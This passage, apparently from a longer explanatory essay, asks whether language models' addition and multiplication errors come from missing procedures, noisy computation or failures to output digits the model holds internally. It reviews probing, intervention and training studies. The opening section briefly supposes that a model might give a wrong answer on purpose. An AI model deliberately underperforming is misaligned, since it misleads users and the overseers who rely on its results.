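# Whether language models' arithmetic and proof errors reflect ignorance or failed computation

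## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that generate text. People now use them for mathematics ranging from adding up a bill to proving theorems, and the models make mistakes across that whole range. Researchers disagree about what such a mistake shows. The model may never have learned how to do the problem, or it may be able to do it but have made an error while working out the answer.

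Suppose a model is asked to add 4718263 and 2541605 and write only the answer, and it writes 7269868. The correct answer is 7259868, so the model wrote 6 instead of 5 in the ten-thousands place. The thousands digits, 8 and 1, add up to 9, one short of a carry, and the model's answer is the one that results from carrying anyway.

Mistakes like this are common. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models pairs of random numbers to add, with 100 pairs at each length from one digit to a hundred, and asked for just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs, and even that version sometimes ran no program or miscopied the result. Most errors were either a wrong carry beside a column that adds up to 9 or 10, or an answer in which the model had shifted one number sideways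 against the other. These two kinds account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, note that deployed models have improved at arithmetic and often hand large calculations to a tool, but still make mistakes. Language models have also produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, so a general weakness in mathematics is not a promising explanation for a bad carry.

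Several other explanations fit the wrong digit. The model may have a *missing procedure*, meaning that it has no method for adding numbers of this length, only shortcuts that happen to work on shorter ones. The error may instead be a *performance failure*, in which the model has a sound method but makes a mistake in one column or needs more steps than a bare answer allows. It may also be an *access failure*, in which the correct digit is present inside the model but does not reach the output. In principle, the model might also give a wrong answer on purpose. A model has a *missing belief* if it does not hold the true answer in any form that could guide what it says or does. Whether that is also the case here depends partly on which of these explanations is right and partly on what a belief is.

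The explanations are hard to distinguish even with good data. Bie and colleagues found that in several models the carry errors look independent, as though the model had a fixed chance of failing at each difficult column. That suggests a method with occasional slips, but they conclude that current models are "not finding reliable implementations for addition", which suggests a missing procedure. A simple calculation shows why both descriptions are tempting. About one column in five is difficult in their sense. If a model failed at one such column in fifty, it would get roughly 99% of three-digit sums right but only about two thirds of hundred-digit sums. It would clearly have a method for the short sums, but it is less clear whether it would have one for the long sums, even though it would be doing the same thing in both cases.

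### Necessary questions

A *necessary question* is one whose true answer could not have been different, such as what two numbers add up to or whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms. Which city is the capital of Kazakhstan is not a necessary question. The capital was Almaty until the government moved in 1997, and no one could work that out by reasoning alone. A model that gets a capital wrong may do so because the fact was not in its training text.

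Even with ordinary facts like these, a wrong answer does not prove ignorance. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three mid-sized models each trivia question six times. They counted a model as lacking the knowledge if it never gave the right answer and as having it if it always did. They then changed the prompts for the questions a model knew. Some changes were misleading, such as placing other questions with false answers before the one being tested, while the mildest only added a request for factual and precise answers. Depending on the model and the change, between 4% and 24% of the previously reliable answers were now wrong. Mistral-7B, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but under the mildest change it answered the Pacific. Adding an instruction to be accurate despite any problems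 in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the models had known, but at most 3.2% of the errors where they had lacked the answer.

Half of this test does not work for sums. Six failures to name the ocean are decent evidence that the fact is not in the model, but six failures to add two twenty-digit numbers show only that the model has not memorized that sum, which is true of nearly every long sum. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, and no training text could contain more than a tiny share of them. Models still get many of the missing sums right, so a sum's absence from the training data cannot explain why a model failed at it. A right answer depends on the digits, which are in the question, and on the rules of addition, which the model may or may not have learned in a usable form.

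Both easy and hard problems complicate the distinction between ignorance and failed computation. A model may recall the answer to 7 + 5 just as it recalls a capital city. A theorem can follow from axioms that a model has memorised, while its proof depends on an idea that the model cannot find. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) also separates the representation of numbers from the execution of procedures on them, and classes the well-known error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 as a failure of representation. On that view, the model misreads the numerals before it starts calculating, so even a perfect procedure would not prevent the error.

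### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text in *tokens*, units that may be words, parts of words or digits. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. The Qwen models that Bolton and colleagues tested take one digit at a time, while Llama 3 has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits. GPT-5 splits a run of digits into threes from the left, so 4718263 becomes 471, 826 and 3. The split seems to affect accuracy, since Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 adds more accurately when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end.

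To produce one token, the model runs its input through all of its layers once. This is a *forward pass*, and the numbers computed inside the model during it are its *activations*. The token then joins the input for the next pass. People add from the right because carries travel to the left, but a model that gives only the answer has to write the leftmost digits first. For example, 1234 + 8765 is 9999, but 1234 + 8766 is 10000. Changing the last digit of the problem by one changes the first digit of the answer, so the model already has to account for every carry in the pass that produces the first digit.

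*Written working*, also called chain of thought or reasoning, is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It helps because the model can write down one column and its carry for later passes to read. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical results that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single forward pass. In theory, each extra token a transformer writes widens the range of what it can compute.

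A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used probes on a small model, Qwen3-4B, while it added three ten-digit numbers. In a smaller sum, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column carries 1, so the tens digit of the answer is 5. Probes could read such column totals and carries from the activations at a single position. They could also read both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit, including when the two differed.

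That looks like direct evidence of an access failure, but *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives two warnings. A sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task itself, in which case the probe is doing the addition. A model also might not use the information that a probe can read.

### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance into linguistics in the 1960s, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when a task requires that knowledge, so a failure can hide an ability. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who speaks only English, however, cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin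 because they lack the knowledge.

Psychologists can test whether a failure reflects missing knowledge or some other obstacle by removing the obstacle. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. When researchers show them objects floating without support, the babies stare for longer, as if surprised, suggesting that they know something about gravity. The same approach can also confirm a lack of competence. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since signing doesn't require speech, a lack of competence became a much better explanation for his failure.

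Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "knowledge", which may seem loaded when applied to a computer program, and distinguish competence from performance instead. Competence is the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely behaviour in fact meets that standard. They complain that people who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that succeeds had memorised the answer or found a shortcut, they argue, but seldom ask whether something prevented a model that fails from using an ability it has. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a recent survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), fits this description rather well. It takes decisive failure at face value, as "exposing clear deficiencies", but treats adequate but unstable performance as a sign of hidden vulnerabilities.

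Millière and Rathkopf name three things that can keep a model from showing an ability it has. A test may demand an unrelated skill. It may allow too little computation, as when a student must solve in their head a problem they could easily solve on paper. Or another process inside the model may interfere. Their example of interference comes from small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Such a network can already have formed a general method while memorised answers still spoil its results on new sums. Its results improve once further training removes the memorised answers.

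Not everyone accepts that the distinction applies to language models. The linguist Roni Katzir holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, and that more time and resources would not help it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, take his reasoning to be that a network always computes its next-word probabilities in full, so its errors can't be put down to fatigue or distraction. Their experiments are evidence against his view. They tested whether six models had learned points of English grammar and meaning, both by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to rival words or sentences and by asking it directly. After "The keys to the cabinet", one can check whether "are" is more probable than "is", or ask the model which word should come next. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave better results.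 A model can evidently fail a question about grammar even when its probabilities follow the grammar.

Katzir seems right about a single forward pass, which has a fixed amount of computation and cannot be extended. The argument is much weaker for a whole answer, because a model that is allowed to write out its working runs more passes.

People can also stretch "ideal conditions" until no failure counts against a model. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly proposes that a failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. Under this rule, anyone who blames a wrong sum on a slip must also show that a slip explains the error at least as well as ignorance of addition does, which takes more evidence than the wrong sum itself.

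### Tests that tell the explanations apart

Researchers get the extra evidence in six main ways. Several change the *elicitation*, meaning the prompt, format, working, tools or training used to bring out what a model can do.

| Test | Positive result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Look inside the model | A probe reads the right answer from the activations during a wrong one | Access failure |
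| Allow more computation | The model succeeds with written working, or with more of it | Performance failure: the first attempt was too short |
| Supply the method | The model succeeds once the prompt sets out the steps | Missing procedure, or a known one that the model had not called on |
| Change the format | The model succeeds when the same problem comes in another form | Access failure: the first form stood in the way |
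| Ask again | The model succeeds on most repeats of the question | Performance failure: a slip |
| Retrain | A little further training removes the error | Most of the procedure was already there |

Millière and Rathkopf call looking inside a model the most direct way to find out whether something is suppressing an ability. This can reveal information that the model does not report. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a probe (a classifier on a model's activations) scored 0.85 at separating the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The essay cautions, however, that "a model need not use everything it contains". Interventions can help test whether a model uses a representation. van Duijn and colleagues describe a small network that had learned to predict legal moves in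 the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations and flipped a piece, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. A probe alone could not have shown that the network was using the representation.

Asking a model again helps identify correct answers it reached by luck, as well as chance errors. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models on pairs of questions about chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations. As the chains grew from 4 to 1,024 links, GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 98.3% to 73.1%, and the share of pairs in which it answered both questions correctly fell from 97.0% to 56.8%. Consistent answers alone don't establish competence, though, because weak models can give consistent answers that are both wrong.

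Retraining is probably the hardest of the six to interpret. Ni counts further training on varied numerical examples among the most consistently effective remedies for arithmetic errors in models that have finished their main training. But such training can teach a model a new method or bring out one it already had, and improved scores don't distinguish the two. The amount of training helps somewhat in telling them apart, since a handful of examples can hardly teach long addition from nothing, while many thousands might.

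## Carry errors in addition, and whether the right digit is inside the model

The model that answered 7269868 instead of 7259868 carried a 1 out of a column that adds up to only 9. A pocket calculator never does this, because each of its carries is exactly 0 or 1. Wen and colleagues argue that a language model instead estimates a quantity that can take any value, such as 0.98, and then rounds it down to a whole number. This theory, the *Noisy Quantization Model*, explains why carry errors gather at particular columns. It is also relevant to whether the right digit was inside the model.

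### A carry as a rounded estimate

In 123 + 392 + 136, the digits add up to 5 in the hundreds column, 14 in the tens and 11 in the units. These are the *column sums*, before any carrying. The hundreds digit of the answer depends on its own column sum, 5, and on the carry that arrives from the right. The *carry potential*, Φ, is everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column. For the hundreds column it is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1, so the hundreds digit is 6. In general, if r₁ is the column sum one place to the right, r₂ the column sum two places to the right, and so on, then

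Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the true carry is the whole-number part of Φ.

The theory then adds noise. It assumes that the model's estimate of Φ is off by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the model rounds this faulty estimate down. An error occurs only if the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of an error is

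P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The term with δ covers missed carries, in which the estimate falls below the whole number it should have stayed above. The term with 1 − δ covers false carries, in which the estimate reaches the next whole number.

Suppose σ is 0.05. At a potential of 0.98 the true carry is 0, but the estimate produces a carry of 1 if it rises by just 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations, which has a probability of Q(0.4), about 34%. At a potential of 1.5 the nearest whole number is ten standard deviations away, so the chance of a wrong carry is practically zero. In the sum of 4718263 and 2541605, the potential at the ten-thousands digit is 0.9868, and the same noise would produce a false carry about 40% of the time.

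### Where the errors fall

To test the theory, Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and asked for only the answer. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so that no error could result from an earlier one. At the position they studied most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one.

They then plotted the rate of off-by-one errors against the carry potential. The curve is a row of U shapes, with high error rates near 1 and 2 and low rates around 1.5. The formula fits the curve with an R² of 0.80, so it accounts for about four fifths of the variation, and the best-fit noise level, σ, is about 0.05. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B show the same shape, with σ of about 0.05 and 0.07. Noise increases as more numbers are added, with σ rising to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five.

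The theory predicts where errors fall better than how many there are. In sums of three random numbers, noise of 0.05 should make the carry wrong in about 4% of columns, so about two thirds of ten-digit sums should be entirely right. But in the study's correction experiments, Qwen3-4B got only 28.1% of such sums right. Perhaps large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution, or the noise varies between positions. Either way, 0.05 looks too low as an overall measure of how unreliable the model's carries are.

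"Noise" here means whatever makes the model's estimate too high for one sum and too low for another, for reasons nobody has worked out. The experimenters had the model always write its most probable digit, so the same sum would get the same answer every time, even if it was wrong. This makes the errors unlike human slips of attention, although they look random across a large set of sums.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) offer a rival account that doesn't involve noise. They argue that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in the next column add up to 8 or less, that column cannot produce a carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, it must. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right, so on this account the model guesses. By their calculation, this rule would get the first digit of a three-digit answer right 97.4%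 of the time, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a tenth of columns add up to 9, so the rule should score only about 95%, and the models mostly do a little better than that.

The more direct evidence is stronger. Both models did well on sums in which the next column to the right was enough to determine the carry, and badly on sums in which the digits in that column added up to 9, so that the carry depended on the column after it. While the models were producing the hundreds digit, probes at every layer identified the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time. The models seem not to have worked out the units digit at all, although a carry from the units can change the hundreds digit.

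The two accounts predict different error rates for sums like these. If the next column adds up to 9 and the one after it to 0, the potential is 0.90, and noise of 0.05 gives a false carry 2% of the time. If both columns add up to 9, the potential is 0.99 and the false carry rate is 42%. A model that used only the next column and guessed at random would fail half the time in both cases. The smooth sides of the bathtub curve fit the noisy estimate better, at least for Qwen3-4B.

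In practice, though, the two accounts are similar. Noise of 0.05 equals half a unit in the next column to the right and five units in the column after that. A model with this much noise can use the next column, make some use of the one after it, and make almost no use of columns further right. One could describe it as having an imprecise method for whole numbers or a fairly good method for two columns.

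### What a digit looks like inside a model

Whether a probe can find the right digit depends partly on how models represent numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that found numbers arranged on circles. A number n sits at the point (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T), where T is the period of the circle. When T is 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share one point, so the circle records the last digit. A model can combine circles with different periods, which amounts to building a number out of waves, so researchers call these *Fourier* representations. If the activations also encode the number's size along a straight line, the circle stretches into a *helix*. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported such helixes in general-purpose models.

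If a model represents numbers as points on a circle, it can add two numbers with angles a and b by finding the angle a + b, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A small error in that angle then produces a neighbouring digit, which would fit the off-by-one errors. However, a closed circle would also make 0 and 9 neighbours, and Wen and colleagues found them at opposite ends of a row of digits in Qwen3-4B's last layer.

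The wave pattern is common across models. Štefánik and colleagues compared eight models from three families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies in their number tokens were the same in every model. They also found that probes built to look for waves could read numbers that a general-purpose tool missed. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may not match the way the model encodes it.

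### Reading the true digit

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for the right answer inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model that writes one digit at a time. The model got about 1% of roughly 320,000 three-digit sums wrong, almost always in the hundreds digit. The researchers assembled 800 sums, about half of which the model had gotten wrong, and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. They trained probes on 70% of these sums to read the true hundreds digit and tested them on the rest.

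One probe projected the activations onto a plane and decoded the digit from the angle, like the hand of a clock with ten hours. In the last few layers, this probe and two more flexible ones decoded the true digit over 90% of the time, about as often as similar probes decoded the digit the model was about to write. A probe that decoded the digit from a position along a straight line failed at both. The model got about half of the sums wrong, so a probe that was right 90% of the time overall must have been right on at least 80% or so of those errors.

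The activations also contain the digits of both numbers, so the probe may have been doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5 of the model's 26, where probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If a probe could do the whole sum from those digits, it should have found the answer at layer 5 too, but probes found it only in much deeper layers. The model must therefore do some of the addition in the layers between.

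The check does not rule out that the probe does the last step itself. The model's deeper layers may contain a column sum and a rough carry, which the probe then combines. The researchers think it most plausible that the probes refine "partial, noisy information about the result". A probe might also learn the pattern of the model's errors. If Gemma 2 2B often missed carries and seldom added false ones, a probe trained on a few hundred errors could learn to add 1 in borderline cases, even where the activations contained no information about the right digit.

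### What probes find when the output is wrong

Wen and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-4B's activations. At the fifth digit of the answer, the probes identified the model's output digit with 98.81% accuracy and the true digit with 94.85%, and predicted whether the output was correct with 82.41% accuracy. The researchers made carries of 0, 1 and 2 equally common at this position, so a probe that used only the column sum would have found the true digit about a third of the time. The much higher accuracy on the true digit shows that the activations also contain information about the carry.

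But a probe can score high by correctly predicting the digits that the model also gets right. To see how much the probes added, the researchers replaced the model's digits with a probe's predictions of the true digits, this time at every position. The share of correct digits rose only from 86.26% to 89.13%. The replacement corrected 31.73% of the wrong digits but made about 2% of the right ones wrong.

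They also tried a consistency check that used one probe to read the column sum and another to read the carry potential. If the output digit did not match the two readings, the method replaced it with the digit that did. The strict version corrected 44.39% of the wrong digits but made so many right ones wrong that the share of sums with every digit correct fell from 28.1% to 23.2%. A more tolerant version kept the output digit if a carry potential within 0.1 of the reading could explain it. It corrected 30.46% of the wrong digits and raised the share of fully correct sums to 32.4%.

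To find where the strict method failed, they gave it the true carry or the true column sum and had it read only the other value. It corrected 69.3% of the wrong digits with the true carry and 65.4% with the true column sum. Any remaining errors came from the value it read, so these figures are also the accuracies of the column-sum probe and the carry probe, respectively, on those digits.

| What the probes read in Qwen3-4B | Accuracy when the output digit was right | Accuracy when the output digit was wrong |
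|---|---|---|
| The true digit, directly | 97.7% | 31.7% |
| The column sum | 99.0% | 69.3% |
| The carry | 94.6% | 65.4% |
| The column sum and the carry together | 93.9% | 42.3% |

On the digits that the model got wrong, the carry probe's 65.4% accuracy is about 15 percentage points better than always assuming a carry of 1. Errors gather just below and just above potentials of 1 and 2. The true carry is 0 in the lowest of these four groups, 1 in the middle two, and 2 in the highest. With random digits the groups should be about the same size, so someone who knew only the column sum and always assumed a carry of 1 would find the correct digit in about half of these cases. On the digits that the model got right, the same rule would score about 70%, and the probe scored 94.6%. A probe can therefore still read some information about the carry when the model errs, but much less than when the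 model is right.

The low score for the column sum is harder to explain, because the theory attributes the errors to the carry. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may come from adding the column incorrectly. The low score may also be partly due to their looking at the last layer, where the activations cluster around the digit the model is about to write. An earlier layer may have held a column sum that was no longer readable in the last one.

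With other errors, even less of the right answer can be found inside the model. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to recall two numerical facts and add them, with filler tokens instead of written working before the answer. When they got the sum wrong, their activations still contained the two recalled numbers, but the sum was essentially absent. This is a failed computation, because the models had both numbers but did not combine them into a sum they could output.

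If a model has already computed the right digit but something blocks it from the output, prompting the model to try again might release it. Sun and colleagues tried this on word problems that Gemma 2 2B solved in written steps. When a probe flagged a step, they added a remark that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. The best wording corrected 11.8% of the errors that the probe had caught. A similar prompt corrected fewer than one in a thousand of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and about 18% of Gemma-3-4B's. These results weigh against the view that the right answer was already in the model, but they don't refute it, since a remark in the prompt may not affect whatever blocked the answer.

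### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Researchers can test whether a model uses a carry by changing the carry inside the model and checking whether the output changes to match, as they did with the Othello board.

Wen and colleagues did this for columns whose sum ended in 3, so that a carry of 1 gives a 4 and a carry of 2 gives a 5. They averaged the last-layer activations for correct 4s and for correct 5s, then pushed individual activations along the line between the two averages. A push of about 0.1 turned a wrong 5, with a true potential of 1.96, into a 4. A wrong 4, with a potential of 2.00, needed a push of 0.3 to become a 5. Correct digits with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36 changed only after pushes of about 0.5, so the errors were evidently closer to the border between the two digits.

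This does not demonstrate that the model calculates with a carry potential. The last layer comes just before the output, and its activations for a 4 and a 5 differ because the model is about to write different digits. Pushing the activations for one towards those for the other would probably change the digit even if the line between them had nothing to do with carrying.

A later study set a harder test. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, examined two training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct while it solved sums with written working. At the end of the prompt, probes identified the carry into a column 71% to 74% of the time, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then chose sums in which reversing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and tried to reverse it from inside:

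- Pushing the activations along the direction that the probe had found had no more effect than pushing them in random directions.
- A method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two sums produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs at the earlier stage and 12.5% in the finished model.
- Copying in the activations of the eight tokens before the column, from a sum with the opposite carry, never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

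Dalton points out that the model may spread a carry over more tokens and layers than these methods reached. Also, a model that has just written "carry 1" can get the carry from the text, so it does not need to keep it in one place internally. The results therefore do not contradict the findings on answers given without working, but they do show that detecting a carry inside the model can give little control over it.

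The causal evidence about the calculation as a whole is better. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), 13 models each read problems with the sign flipped, while the researchers restored the activations that a set of arithmetic units had shown for the original problem. This moved the models back towards the original answer most strongly on problems they normally got right. The result suggests that the units that usually do the arithmetic contribute less when a model errs, which again points to a failure during the calculation.

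Štefánik and colleagues instead supplied the answer by pushing activations towards the wave pattern for the correct result. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The later layers could evidently produce the right output from a clearly represented number. But the researchers had to know the answer to choose the pattern, so the experiment does not show that the model had the answer itself.

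### Which carry errors are access failures

A carry error is an access failure only if, when the model made the error, its activations contained the right digit, or both the column sum and the carry, in a form the model ordinarily uses. The best candidates are Gemma 2 2B's errors on three-digit sums, because probes could recover the right digit in most of them, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses the information the probes recover.

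Most of Qwen3-4B's errors look more like noisy computation. The probes could read both ingredients in fewer than half of them, and some of those readings would have been right by chance. Supplying the true carry helped a great deal, but the carry was the part the model had got wrong. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B may be better described as lacking a procedure, at least when they have to answer without writing out their working. They never seem to use the units digits when they write the hundreds digit.

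In borderline cases, decoding cannot settle whether the model contains the right carry. Suppose the true potential is 1.98 and the model's estimate is 2.01, so that it carries 2 instead of 1. A probe trained on thousands of sums labelled with their true answers might learn that, in sums of this kind, the border between carrying 1 and carrying 2 lies at 2.02, and so read the carry correctly. The probe could succeed because the model's estimate was very nearly right, but the right carry was not in the model, because the probe needed the labels to learn where to put the border.

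It is unclear how much of this applies to larger models, because the probing experiments on carries used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers can see only the answers of models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Anthropic has traced how one Claude model adds 36 and 59, but the model got that sum right, so the trace does not show how an error happens. Bie and colleagues found that most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carry errors, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the digits of the two numbers, which a theory of carries does not explain.

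Bie and colleagues found that carry errors look independent. The finding comes from sums with exactly 15 difficult columns, and the pattern was clearest in Gemma 3 27B. Noise would produce roughly that pattern after averaging over the digits further right. So would a model that looked one column ahead and guessed whenever it found a 9.

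## Multiplication, and procedures that training did not produce

The addition errors were hard to classify because the models could add fairly well and failed mostly at particular columns. Multiplication offers a clearer comparison. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of the same design on the same four-digit multiplication problems. One learned to multiply perfectly, and another got almost every answer wrong.

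### Why the middle digits are hard

In long multiplication, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other. The results are the *partial products*. If we count digits from the right, starting at zero, then a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two numbers, and the partial product aᵢbⱼ belongs in column i + j. The column sum is the total of the partial products in a column:

sₖ = the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

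Adding the carry from the column to the right gives what this section calls the *running value*:

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

The last digit of the running value ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits, ⌊ĉₖ/10⌋, are the carry rₖ into the next column. The calculation for 34 × 12 runs as follows.

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
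| Units | 4 × 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 4 × 1 and 3 × 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 408.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers produces 16 partial products. The units column contains one of them and the thousands column contains four, and the carry into the thousands column depends on six more. The carries are also much larger than in addition. Adding three numbers never produces a carry above 2, but 9999 × 9999 produces a carry of 35.

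The first and last digits of the product are easier than the middle ones. The last digit needs only one partial product, and the first depends mostly on the rough size of the answer, which the leading digits of the two factors nearly determine. For the middle digits, the model needs the exact sum of many partial products.

The written digits also leave out the carry. Running values of 4, 14 and 34 all put a 4 in the answer, so a model that writes no intermediate steps cannot read the carry from its output. For each new digit, it has to get the carry from its earlier activations or recompute it from the factors.

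### One small network, trained three ways

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products. They wrote the numbers with the units digit first, so the network produced its answer in the same order as a person doing long multiplication. This order avoids the difficulty that models have in addition when they must write the leftmost digit before any of the carries.

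Standard training shows the network only problems and answers. Trained this way, the network got under 1% of products right, and a version with 12 layers did no better.

They then trained a second two-layer network on multiplication problems with written working that listed the partial products and kept a running total. After each round of training, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until none was left. By the end, this network answered directly, like the first, and got every product in the test set right.

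To find the difference inside the networks, the researchers changed a single digit of a factor and measured how far the scores for each digit of the answer moved. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to the lower digits of the factors, as they should, but many of these connections were missing in the failed network. The researchers also trained probes to read the running value from the activations, and the probes were much more accurate on the successful network.

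They also traced part of the successful network's method. Transformers use *attention* to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the first layer, each attention unit picked out a pair of digits to multiply, and the network stored the product at the current token's position. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, the second layer collected the stored products needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit, for example, it collected a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as products from the columns to the right.

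The failed network quickly learned the units, the tens and the first digit of the answer, and later the hundreds, but its progress on the other four digits stalled. It got about 81% of individual digits right, which means about one and a half wrong digits per product. If the four easier digits were nearly always right, the four middle ones must have been right about 60% of the time, which is far better than guessing. A score for individual digits therefore makes the network look like a decent multiplier that makes a few slips, although it almost never got a whole product right.

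To check their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network without any written working, but also trained it to make the running value readable from two of its attention units as it wrote each digit. This network got 99% of products right.

That result is strong evidence that the first network was missing a procedure. Two layers and one forward pass per digit are enough to multiply four-digit numbers, so the network did not fail because it had too little computation. An access failure is also unlikely. The probes' poor results are only weak evidence against one, but the experiment with changed digits doesn't rely on a probe, and it showed that the middle digits did not depend on information needed to compute them. The network also did not just need more practice of the same kind, since its accuracy was no better after 60 rounds of training than after 13, and it got only about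 1% of its own training examples right.

Transformers can therefore carry out the multiplication procedure, but the first network's training did not produce it. Increasing a model's size may also help. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) reached 95%.

These networks were trained only on multiplication problems. A general language model is trained on many explanations of long multiplication, so it may have learned a method that it can carry out in writing even if it never developed one that works within its forward passes.

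### Long distances or a bad layout

Bai and colleagues blame *long-range dependencies*. Each middle digit depends on many digits elsewhere in the text, and standard training converged on a partial solution that missed some of those connections. Wei (2026) disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. A child doing long multiplication on paper looks at only a few neighbouring digits at a time. Wei argues that the long distances appear because researchers write the problem as a single line of digits and give it to a network that must finish in a fixed number of steps.

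Wei put the partial products on a two-dimensional grid instead, using binary numbers. In binary, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11, and all four partial products are 1. The diagonals of the grid add up to 1, 2 and 1, and after carrying, the answer is 1001, which is 9. A network with 321 parameters learned to update each cell of the grid from the cells next to it, and repeated that update until nothing changed. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six binary digits. It then got every test product right, at lengths up to 4,096 binary digits.

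This is an impressive result, but the network had a lot of help. The grid already contained the partial products, and during training the network saw the correct next step for thousands of half-finished calculations. It had to learn the steps of a procedure Wei had chosen, whereas Bai's first network had to find one from answers alone.

The layout can't be the whole explanation either. Wei gave the same grid to several other networks, including three versions of a transformer. They learned the single steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat those steps on grids larger than the ones in training. Wei replies that the layout and the architecture have to suit each other, which seems right but considerably weakens the claim about layout.

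The two sides disagree less about capacity. Wei accepts that transformers can learn to multiply numbers of a fixed length, and cites 2024 work by Qiu and colleagues that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by reversing the order of the answer's digits, adding layers and choosing the training examples more carefully. Whichever side is right about the cause, standard training failed to produce a procedure that the network had the capacity to learn. The dispute matters more for deciding how to fix that failure.

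### Wrong digits that are still odd or even as they should be

A model without a complete procedure may still have parts of one, and its errors can show which parts. In an October 2026 study, Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems and asked for just the answer. They first tried the theory that explains addition errors by noise in the carry, but its best fit on two-digit products was worse than a flat line.

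They found a different pattern in the tens column. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of the wrong digits had the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even). Random errors would keep the parity only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right digit's parity. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4.

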